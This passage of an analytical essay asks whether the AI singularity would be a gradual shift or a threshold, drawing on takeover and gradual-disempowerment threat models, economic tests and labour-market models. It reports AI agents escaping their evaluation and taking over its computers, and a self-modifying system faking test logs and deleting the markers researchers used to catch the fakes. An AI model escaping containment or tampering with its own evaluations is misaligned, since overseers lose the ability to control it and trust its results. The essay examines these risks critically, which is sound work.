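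Christiano sees the early part of a takeover in this escape. In Wiblin's summary of his reading, the agents took over the computers running their evaluation, and events went almost as they would in an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano therefore treats the escape as a step towards independence and doesn't claim that people lost the power to reverse course.

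Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, responded to claims by Altman and Elon Musk that the singularity had arrived by pointing to the agents' lack of independence. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that the agents did break out, but they set no goals of their own and couldn't sustain themselves. They were trying to finish a task people had given them. He also pointed out that OpenAI could shut them down, so people had kept the power to reverse course.

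Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, blame the escape on poor containment. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Crowcroft calls the incident "incompetence on both sides". He says engineers routinely build secure environments, and that he helped design one for confidential data in Britain's National Health Service. Marcus thinks OpenAI's ordinary safety filters would have prevented the attack if the company had left them in place. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that he expects AI to worsen dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but sees no credible way for it to cause human extinction in the near term.

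All three critics are right that the incident was not a point of no return. Jackson's point about the assigned task is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI without goals of its own could still resist being switched off in order to finish the task it was given. Crowcroft and Marcus show that OpenAI could have prevented this escape, but not that the same precautions would contain a much more capable system. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that Claude had broken out of a test and hacked several organizations, which weakens the idea that one careless company was to blame. If leading companies often fail at routine containment, those failures are part of the risk.

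Christiano's reading also has a weakness, because an attempted takeover and a badly contained test would look alike in their early stages. The incident shows that AI agents can cooperate to get past a barrier, but it doesn't show how likely they are to develop the ambition that was missing.

### Handing over control by degrees

On the gradual account, humans could lose control without any AI seeking power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence because institutions stop needing them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture depends on people to create it and pass it on. This dependence gives people leverage even where they have no vote. AI could end the dependence and so remove that leverage.

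The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes how humans would lose control in each area. In the economy, AI replaces human labour and then takes over economic decisions. In culture, a flood of AI-generated material changes which ideas and customs survive, and some of it may exploit human weaknesses. Government becomes a bureaucracy run by AI, which may be very effective but no longer lets citizens take part.

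Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. A person who earns nothing pays no income tax and can't threaten to strike, so a government has less reason to listen to them. If AI also produces most of what they read and watch, they may not notice that the government has stopped listening. At every step, the firm or ministry that replaces people with AI may have good reasons, such as lower costs or fewer mistakes.

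One of the paper's co-authors, David Krueger, makes a similar point in the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He says that people already delegate life-or-death decisions in war to AI, and that they hand over more power as AI automates more of society. Jones (2026), in a lecture at Gresham College in London, uses the example of driving. A person first drives the car, then supervises it while it mostly drives itself, and finally becomes a passenger who has stopped paying attention. The danger comes from the passenger's lost skill and attention, and doesn't require the car to have goals of its own.

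Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who studies AI, describes a different slow route. She contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a single event causes the catastrophe, with "accumulative" risks, in which many smaller harms add up. Her scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Together these harms weaken a society's ability to recover until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

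For example, a society that needs eight years to recover from a serious shock will recover fully each time if shocks come every ten years. If they come every six years instead, each one arrives before the society has recovered from the last, so the damage builds up even though no shock is worse than before.

Kasirzadeh's account ends in a collapse that everyone would notice. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions no longer serve people, but they can still work very well, with rising output and few mistakes.

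### A point of no return that nobody sees

A slow process can contain a point of no return because people's ability to respond to an emergency may decline while everything they can observe stays the same. Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers who can run its electricity grid by hand. It gives the job to AI and stops training new engineers, and each year 10 percent of those remaining leave. Running the grid without AI would take 800 engineers. In an emergency, each engineer could train one new engineer a year, so their number could double annually, and the country could hold out for two years before running out of essential supplies.

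| Years since the handover | Engineers left | Engineers after two years of emergency training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | More than enough |
| 10 | 349 | 1,395 |
| 15 | 206 | 824 |
| 16 | 185 | 741 |
| 20 | 122 | 486 |

Between the fifteenth and sixteenth years, the country loses the ability to switch off the AI and survive. Nothing noticeable happens that year. The lights stay on, the AI makes no mistakes, and about 20 engineers leave, fewer than in any earlier year. To find the date, someone would have to know how fast engineers could train others and how long the supplies would last, and nobody has a pressing reason to measure either while the grid works.

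The country could still retreat slowly, by training engineers for several years while the AI keeps running the grid. It has therefore not yet reached a point of no return when it can no longer switch the AI off at short notice. It reaches that point if the people who want to retreat can no longer make the government or the grid company do so. A general strike can stop most of the economy while people do most of the work, but if AI does 95 percent of the work, a strike can directly stop no more than 5 percent of it. A government may then wait for the strikers to give up.

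The same decline would make the takeover Christiano describes easier, since society would be too dependent on an AI that wanted control to switch it off. Both accounts can therefore be true of the same future, with years of growing dependence followed by one decisive episode.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička argues that these gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described because they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He says Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh rely only on feedback that makes the trend worse, such as job losses that weaken democracy, and ignore feedback that slows it, such as opposition provoked by the harm.

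Jedlička thinks they make this mistake because they treat technology as the main cause of social change. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. How people interpret AI also matters. If depositors believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, widespread fear of losing control could change how governments and firms use AI before anyone has lost control. Jedlička expects such reactions to make the future branch, reverse or change suddenly, so social conflict could cause a break even if the technology improved smoothly.

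The objection is partly right about Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss resistance mostly as a refusal to adopt AI, and they expect that decision-makers who refuse it will eventually lose out to those who adopt it. That explains why a single firm or ministry might give in, but not why a mass movement would fail to change the rules for everyone, when such movements have often succeeded. Opposition was also visible by September 2026. According to a comment under Christiano's statement, Senator Bernie Sanders had by then announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

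However, Jedlička's own summaries contain part of the answer. People who lose their jobs can no longer strike, and people whose government no longer lets them take part can no longer vote it out. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have a reason to expect opposition to weaken over time, even if they say too little about the conflict along the way. Kasirzadeh's scenario also includes an opposing force, society's resilience, which AI gradually wears down.

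The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Suppose strikes and elections can force a change of course only for the first 12 years. If most people turn against the handover in year 8, they can reverse it, but by year 15 it is too late. Jedlička has good grounds for expecting opposition, but he offers no evidence that it would come early enough. That may be harder to show, since AI would bring many people cheaper goods and better services in the meantime.

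Conflict could also speed up the loss of control. Jedlička's own history of nuclear weapons shows how war and rivalry led governments, companies and scientists to develop military technology faster. A government that feared a rival or its own citizens might hand more decisions to AI, because AI acts faster than people and doesn't go on strike. Some other mechanisms he lists, such as people's attachment to AI and the difficulty of abandoning systems already in use, would make a handover harder to reverse.

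His point that countries will adopt AI at different speeds is a better reason for hope. In the grid example, a country that had kept its engineers could lend some to a neighbour that hadn't, and the neighbour could then switch off its AI after the sixteenth year. This works only while some countries hold back, and competition from the others would put them at a disadvantage.

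## Whether anyone could tell that the threshold had been crossed

If a point of no return can pass unnoticed, people who announce that the singularity has arrived should explain how they know. Three of the most prominent people in AI made such announcements in 2026.

Elon Musk announced the singularity in January, according to Marcus in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, and again in July, when he wrote "We are in the Singularity" under a post about recent AI advances. Live Science reports that he meant AI systems that hacked outside companies and solved open mathematical problems. These events surprised people, so they are relevant to two meanings of "a discrete event": a jump in capability and a limit to prediction. But a surprise counts as a jump only if someone had measured the trend and the result is far above it. The hacking doesn't show that people have lost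 control for good, because OpenAI shut its agents down.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later he explained that by "singularity" he means "the era that we're in" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*). This is the gradual view, which needs no threshold. Hassabis told Axios that he had chosen provocative words to make governments and economists prepare faster (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He still expected AGI around 2030, and had so far seen only "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make engineers more productive.

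In a podcast published in late July, Sam Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" and added "This is the moment" (both quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez). Together, the remarks treat the singularity as both a period and a point in time. His 2025 essay did the same when it said humanity was past the event horizon. It also said that humanity was still only close to building superintelligence (quoted in The Debrief's *We Are Past the Event Horizon*). Altman's claim therefore requires a point of no return before superintelligence, and he has offered little evidence for one.

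### Marcus's reply

Marcus answered that, as far as he knew, none of these executives had defined the term. He is right about Altman's essay, which describes what the singularity will feel like but never defines it, and about Musk, who gave no definition with his July post. He is wrong if he means to include Hassabis, who had given a definition two months earlier, but that definition makes the claim nearly impossible to refute, because we are always in the current era. It also fits badly with "foothills", which come before the mountain. Marcus calls the foothills remark "safer" than the others.

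Marcus then tries several definitions of the singularity and finds that the world meets none of them. People haven't merged with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil expects, and the age of abundance that Musk promises hasn't arrived. Some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring again. To test for Good's ultraintelligent machine, Marcus uses ten tasks from a bet he made with the AI researcher Miles Brundage. They include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and by his count AI can do no more than two of the ten.

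The count is a reasonable check on the claim that AI already surpasses people at everything, though Marcus has a bet on the list he is scoring. The rehiring is weaker evidence because, although it counts against abundance, an AI could take over AI research while remaining too expensive or unreliable for most offices.

Marcus says we can still shut AI off "if we want to", and that greed is the main reason we don't. This answers the claim that AI would physically resist, but not the gradual account of losing control, in which competition stops anyone from using a working off switch. If greed has already made stopping impossible in practice, Marcus has unintentionally described a point of no return.

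Academics at the University of Sydney draw a stricter standard from Vinge's 1993 essay: machine intelligence must exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve itself. By this standard, nobody had good grounds to announce the singularity in 2026. Hassabis said in May that AI was not yet improving on its own, and METR found in the autumn that people still led the research at Anthropic.

### Three reasons a crossing might go unnoticed

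Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, doubts that anyone could date the crossing. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes his comparison with someone falling into a black hole, who will "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off from the rest of the universe forever, although "everything still seems the same as before". He compares today's AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day at work. He sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement and doesn't claim that the threshold has been crossed.

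The comparison shows that ordinary life can continue past a point of no return, so the fact that life feels normal is no evidence that we are safe. It doesn't support Altman's claim either, since life would also feel normal if no horizon were near.

A traveller falling into a black hole could calculate when she would cross the horizon if she knew the hole's mass and her distance from it, so the comparison doesn't show that a crossing is undetectable. The horizon of a black hole that doesn't spin lies about 3 kilometres from the centre for every solar mass, so a hole of four million solar masses has its horizon about 12 million kilometres out. If a great deal of matter is going to fall in later, the horizon already lies further out than today's mass implies. This makes the comparison better, because whether a society can still turn back also depends partly on what other people are about to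 do. With AI, nobody has an equivalent of the mass, so nobody can do the calculation.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, warns against the opposite mistake of seeing a turning point where there is none. He told Live Science that from anywhere on an exponential curve, the way ahead looks "impossibly steep" and the way behind "irrelevantly flat". Suppose a quantity doubles every year. A chart drawn in 2026, with that year's value at the top, shows a steep rise up to 2026. On a chart 20 centimetres tall drawn the same way in 2036, the 2026 value is 0.2 millimetres above the bottom, and the same rise looks flat.

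Seth is right that feeling as if we are at a critical point is not evidence that we are. But his argument assumes that the curve is exponential, which is what the two views disagree about. Someone can test this by recording how long each doubling takes instead of judging how steep the curve looks. If the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then 7, growth is faster than exponential, whatever scale is used to plot it.

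Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made a broader argument twenty years earlier in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He discussed a chart by Kurzweil that shows major events in history following one another ever faster, in a straight line that seems to run out shortly after the present. Kurzweil had stopped the line about 30 years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the day he was writing, it suggested that the singularity was happening then. Kelly thinks Benjamin Franklin would have got the same result in 1800.

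Redrawing the chart ten years later would show whether the predicted date came from the way the chart was drawn. The date would also move ten years if it did, but would stay the same if growth really were heading for a limit at a fixed date. Kelly's criticism is strong against singularities that people read off the shape of a curve, and much weaker against the rest. A river that rises 10 percent an hour has no turning point, yet it overtops the levee at a particular hour because the levee has a fixed height. Machines that can do all of AI research would be a threshold of this kind. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, also wrote that he meant an event horizon, which is difficult to see past, and not a point of infinity.

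Kelly also argues that people can't perceive such a transition from inside. He imagines a caveman trying, without success, to tell the others around a fire that they have begun to talk. "The discontinuity can only be seen in retrospect," Kelly writes, and he concludes that the singularity is a continuum, not a discrete event. That doesn't follow, because if later generations can see a discontinuity, there was one, whether or not the people living through it noticed. Kelly even calls the change real, "a change in the rules of the game", which is close to what the threshold view claims. He does show that announcements made at the time deserve little weight. Hassabis also appealed to hindsight when he told an audience at Stanford in June that in ten years people will realize they were standing in the foothills, a prediction nobody can check until 2036 (Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026)).

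### A boundary with no exact place

The threshold may be impossible to pinpoint because there is no exact moment when it is crossed. Zvi Mowshowitz describes a point at which self-improvement has clearly begun, though it has no exact starting minute, and he takes the same view of losing the ability to change course. Of the events he lists, he treats only death as having a sharp boundary.

People also mean different things by "losing control." After METR's report, the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote that humanity might no longer be in control within 3 to 12 months. One commenter asked what people meant by this, and what would follow if humanity had already lost control three months earlier. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean something much milder.

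The paradox of the heap raises the same kind of difficulty. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion that even 10,000 grains aren't a heap. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails, but hardly anyone concludes that heaps don't exist. Similarly, the lack of an exact starting minute doesn't show that self-improvement never starts.

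The lack of an exact crossing point does not show that the change is gradual. When someone turns up a dimmer switch in half a second, there is no exact instant at which the room becomes bright. The same is true of a sunrise, but that transition takes thousands of times longer. The gradual view requires a long transition. Suppose careful people agreed on a definition but disagreed about when self-improvement started. Estimates ranging from March to June of the same year would not count against the threshold view, but estimates ranging from 2025 to 2045 would.

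The heap is also a poor model of automation, because its grains are all alike. In a chain of research tasks where the remaining human steps limit the speed, raising AI's share from 90 to 91 percent raises the maximum speed by about a tenth, while going from 98 to 99 percent doubles it. So even if automation advances in small, equal steps, most of the speedup can come in a fairly narrow stretch near the end.

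In practice, people deal with vague boundaries by choosing a line. People become adults gradually, but elections need a voting age. That age is somewhat arbitrary, which matters less than setting it before people vote.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, and looks for signs that the United States is heading there.

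His argument depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs, chiefly labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of computing halves compared with wages. With an elasticity of 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as much computing per worker, so their spending on computing rises 19 percent relative to labour. With an elasticity of 0.8, they use about 1.7 times as much, and relative spending falls 13 percent. After ten such halvings, relative spending on computing is 5.7 times as high in the first case and only a quarter as high in the second. Computing therefore gradually comes to dominate the economy and growth keeps rising if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, computing becomes nearly free and a negligible share of spending, and the slow-growing inputs limit growth.

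Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data, most of it ending between 2012 and 2015.

| Expected as the singularity approaches | Result | Time left at the observed trend |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Ambiguous | |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Negative | |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Positive | About 100 years |
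| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Negative | |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Rapid hidden productivity gains outside information technology | Negative | |

Only two of the six tests were positive, both weakly, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. He also expected plenty of warning before it arrived, so people would have time to plan for an economy in which almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

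That warning follows from the model's assumptions. In Nordhaus's main simulation, computing improves by a steady 10 percent a year, the elasticity is 1.25, and growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The simulation contains no AI that speeds up AI research, so it describes a gradual route to explosive growth. The tests are well suited to detecting that route, but a feedback loop inside a few laboratories could run for a year or two before it affected national accounts, and Nordhaus's indicators would look ordinary until then. Christiano's test, based on how fast world output doubles, has the same weakness.

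Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates the exercise every month. The edition of 1 July 2026 keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators and adds nine. The lab rates two of the twelve as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and finds "no decisive evidence" overall. It dropped the elasticity and the hidden productivity gains because it couldn't get regular measurements of them. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, which Nordhaus expected to rise, because the lab thinks the ratio would eventually fall as each machine produced more.

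The lab counts six of the twelve indicators as at least mild evidence of transformation because they exceed 80 percent of the values in simulations based on data up to 2019. Chance alone would produce two or three. But the indicators overlap, and the simulations hold each series near its 2010 level, so a rise that began long before modern AI counts as evidence of transformation. Both of the strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing old upward trends. Growth in output and productivity, where a singularity would matter most, looks normal.

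Even productivity growth is disputed. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reported one expert's view that the long-awaited gains had started and that productivity growth had doubled in 2025. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated growth that year at about 1.9 percent, just below the long-run average. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the source of a gain matters. Output per hour rises by about 2 percent if output grows 2 percent with the same hours, or if output stays flat while hours fall 2 percent. The late-1990s boom was of the first kind, but CSIS finds that recent growth looks more like the second, as in 2009.

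Indicators based on expectations could move earlier. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, which pushes up interest rates, and the Stanford lab's rating for real interest rates went from neutral in its previous edition to mild in July. Investment may also be informative. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and planned to spend about twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that investment on this path makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7 times. That would be a large jump in one sector but far from an unlimited explosion. Investment also reflects companies' expectations, which may be wrong.

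If the change is gradual, the economic indicators should keep drifting upward for decades, with productivity growth rising by perhaps a percentage point or two. If it is a threshold event, they should look unremarkable until AI can replace most labour and then change within a few years. Both views predict roughly what the Stanford lab found in July 2026, so its results don't yet show which is right.

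### Setting a research test in advance

A test of the research loop itself would show sooner whether the threshold had been crossed, provided that someone states the test before the results are in. Zvi reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had given only about a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that AI benchmarks later showed. Because Kokotajlo gave a number, others can see how badly the result fitted his expectations, which they can't do with Musk's list of surprises.

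One possible test uses the doubling times that Seth's argument leaves out. A laboratory would settle on one measure of software quality, record how long each doubling takes, and correct for any change in the growth of computing power. On the threshold view, once AI has taken over the research, each doubling should take less time than the last for many doublings in a row. On the gradual view, a new method may shorten one or two doublings, but the times should then level off or lengthen.

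But a convincing run of shortening doubling times takes time to observe. If doubling times vary at random, three in a row will be in descending order one time in six, and five in a row only one time in 120. The table applies this to the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, in which the doublings take 12 months, 6, 3 and so on.

| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Odds of an unbroken descent by luck | Months until the curve reaches infinity |
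|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 1 in 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 | 1 in 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 1 in 24 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 23.25 | 1 in 120 | 0.75 |

In this extreme case, about three weeks remain by the time the sequence is hard to explain as luck. With returns to research of 2, about seven months would remain after five doublings, and a test that also used the size of each reduction would be conclusive sooner. Still, anyone who waits for near-certainty will have much less time to act than someone who accepts odds of one in six and risks a false alarm.

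The AI being measured would also have to be unable to tamper with the measurements. Fortune (2025) describes an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own code. The system had been faking test logs, and when researchers tried to train it to stop, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the fakes. They caught this easily because they had a record of every code change that the AI couldn't alter. A laboratory that lets AI run its experiments and keep its scores would need a similar record, set up before the results began to matter.

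## What each view forecasts for work

Employment figures are harder to tamper with than a laboratory's own scores, and payroll companies and statistical agencies already publish them regularly. If the singularity is a gradual change, the best forecast for 2030 is a continuation of today's trends. Those trends are a poor guide if it is a threshold event, because most of the change would come after AI takes over AI research.

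Suppose the number of jobs in some occupation has fallen 2 percent a year since 2023. Someone who holds the gradual view would expect about 8 percent fewer jobs four years from now. Someone who expects a threshold in 2028 could expect the same rate of decline for the next two years, and then expect most of the remaining jobs to disappear.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known American evidence comes from the records of ADP, the country's largest provider of payroll software. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used them to follow millions of workers up to June 2026, comparing workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI. It found no evidence that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with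 employment of their peers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since it was first reported in August 2025.

The 19 percent gap compares employment among these young people with employment among their less exposed peers, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of them lost their jobs. If both groups started at 100 and the peers rose to 110, the exposed group would be at 89. If the peers rose to 125, the exposed group would be at 101, possibly without anyone losing a job. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that employment of older workers in the same exposed occupations stayed fairly stable or kept growing.

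Critics doubt that AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, although the original study had tried to control for other economic shocks. The timing gives the critics some support. SIEPR says other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. But a rise in interest rates in 2022 doesn't easily explain a gap that was still widening in 2026. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes all this research as early, which seems right.

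On the gradual view, we can extend the trend. If the gap opened when ChatGPT came out, it has grown by about 5 percentage points a year and would reach about 40 percent by mid-2030 at that pace. That would be very bad for people starting out in those occupations but could still be hard to see in national figures. If young workers in exposed jobs made up 2 percent of the workforce, a 40 percent shortfall would amount to 0.8 percent of all jobs.

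Examples from individual firms are even weaker evidence. The rehiring that Marcus pointed to shows that some firms misjudged what AI can do, but it doesn't show how many judged correctly.

### How wages can rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) show how an economy could approach a collapse in wages while pay is still rising. They divide human work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs to do the task. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet needs very little, and walking over uneven ground needs a lot. People can do all the tasks, and machines can do more complex ones as computing improves. Production needs every task, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another.

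Suppose the economy has one unit of labour and ten units of capital, meaning machines of all kinds, and that a unit of either does the same amount of work on any task both can do. If machines can do 70 percent of the tasks, capital spreads over those tasks and workers concentrate on the other 30 percent. Relative to their shares of the tasks, there are then 14.3 units of capital but only 3.3 units of labour, so labour is scarcer and a unit of it earns more than a unit of capital.

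As machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the tasks that remain. When 91 percent of tasks are automated, human and automated tasks both get 11 units, and labour is no longer scarce. Beyond that point, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. The table gives the results of Korinek and Suh's formulas for this example, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5.

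| Share of tasks that machines do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

As automation increases from 50 to 70 percent, wages rise by about 40 percent. Over the next 20 percentage points, they fall by nearly three quarters, although output keeps growing. Extending the wage trend from the middle of the table would therefore predict a rise when wages actually fall. Workers' share of income is a better warning, because it starts to fall long before wages do.

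The turn is sharper if tasks are harder to substitute for one another. In an example from Korinek and Suh with the same amounts of capital and labour but an elasticity of 0.2, wages seem to grow exponentially until machines do about 80 percent of the tasks, then drop by about 85 percent.

### The race between automation and investment

The table assumes a fixed amount of capital, but automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it. With 100 units of capital instead of ten, labour would stay scarce until machines did 99 percent of the tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether automation, which eventually makes workers too plentiful, moves faster than the investment that makes them scarce again.

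Korinek and Suh work out who gains if some tasks are always too complex for machines. With the values they use in their simulations, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. Their formulas then give the following rates of wage growth.

| Share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run growth in wages per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
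| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| Over 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation helps workers up to a point, then increasingly harms them. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that wages can fall if automation is too fast, even if machines never take over every task. The exact dividing lines shouldn't be taken literally, because the 18 percent figure assumes that a fully automated economy produces half the value of its capital stock every year, and nobody has observed such an economy.

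The authors simulate four futures. Two of them follow a 2023 estimate by Geoffrey Hinton that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Output and wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | They take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year | Both grow about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete; output eventually grows 18 percent a year |
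| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years, and growth takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but never all of them | Wages collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

The last scenario fits neither view neatly. Wages collapse as suddenly as in the aggressive scenario, but they recover after nine years as investment catches up and workers become scarce again.

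The gradual path can also hurt workers. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or certain minerals, that receives a tenth of all income. Wages then peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Wages could keep growing, however, if people insist on humans for enough of the jobs that machines could do, such as those of priests and judges.

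Everyone in the basic model has the same skills, so it can't explain why young workers would suffer first. In a version where skills differ, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while automation makes most people's work much less valuable. Average pay could then look healthy for some time after most people's pay had fallen.

### How weak links slow growth

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) start from a similar picture of work but reach a much calmer forecast. They call the tasks that people still do "weak links", because the scarcest task limits output. As Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future*, we each have 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times as productive.

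The two economists calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, and unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. If AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by a little under a fifth with their preferred elasticity of 0.3. It would rise by half with an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple with 0.75.

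This calculation probably understates the gain, because it assumes the freed office workers stay idle. If they all moved into the work that AI couldn't do, and did it as well as the people already there, the number of workers in those jobs would double. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would then rise by nearly half instead of less than a fifth. Many accountants would need time to become good electricians, so the true gain should lie between these two figures, both of which are modest given the assumption of infinite productivity.

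A one-off gain doesn't settle how fast the economy grows, because AI can also help to produce new ideas. Jones and Tonetti therefore build a feedback loop into their full model:

1. Part of the economy's output pays for research.
2. Research makes machines more productive, and it improves machines faster than people.
3. Firms switch more tasks from people to machines.
4. Output rises, which pays for more research.

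They base the strength of the loop on history. They estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so the share left to people shrank by about 1.7 percent a year. They also calculate that 87 percent of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened without new automation. If the human share kept shrinking by 1.7 percent a year, it would fall from 19 percent of tasks in 2023 to about 16 percent in 2033.

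The loop can sustain explosive growth in their central case if a measure of its feedback exceeds 1. An approximation shows what matters:

feedback = (0.5 + 1.43 × a) / 3

Here a is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the yearly percentage improvement in what people can do, and 3 is the starting growth rate of total output. The 1.43 comes from the elasticity of 0.3. The historical automation rate of 1.7 percent a year gives a feedback just below 1, while the computer industry's rate of about 4 percent gives a feedback of about 2. The dividing line is at roughly 1.75 percent, so the economy as a whole is very close to it.

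The estimated rate of automation is very important to Jones and Tonetti's work, and it is also the weakest part. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people in yearly productivity growth would drop from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

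Even a feedback of 2 doesn't bring sudden change. If the whole economy behaved like the computer industry, growth would pass 6 percent by 2030 and approach 10 percent in 2040. Income would become infinite around 2060 if machines could eventually do everything. If the economy continued as before, growth would reach only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 would be 13 percent higher than if growth had never accelerated.

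### What turns a smooth path into a sudden one

Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last tasks that people do. In one version, 3 percent of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In another, machines take over every task, and growth explodes. If AI continues the historical pattern, the two versions are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

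In Korinek and Suh's model, the same assumption determines what happens to wages. If investors could build new machines instantly whenever it was profitable, the values used in the simulations would put wages at about 27 times the fully automated level when machines did 90 percent of tasks, and about 2,300 times that level at 99 percent. At 100 percent, wages would drop to the fully automated level. These figures are upper limits because nobody can build machines instantly, but they show how steady automation can end in an abrupt fall in wages. Workers become more valuable in the remaining tasks as machines take over the others, but they lose that advantage once machines can do every task.

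So the assumption that machines will eventually do everything does the most to turn a smooth path into a sudden one. Korinek and Suh justify it by pointing out that the human brain has finite computing power, so there must be a limit to how complex a task people can do. That is a good reason to think the limit exists, but not to think machines will reach it soon. Law and custom could also reserve some tasks for people even after machines can do them.

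The forecasts also depend on how essential each task is. When Korinek and Suh let AI automate research, they raise the elasticity between tasks to 1 to keep the mathematics manageable. No single task can then hold back the whole economy, and output grows toward infinity before machines have taken over every task. Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 rules that out, at least while some fixed share of the work still needs people. The disagreement is therefore partly about how powerful AI will be and partly about how well an economy can work around what AI can't do.

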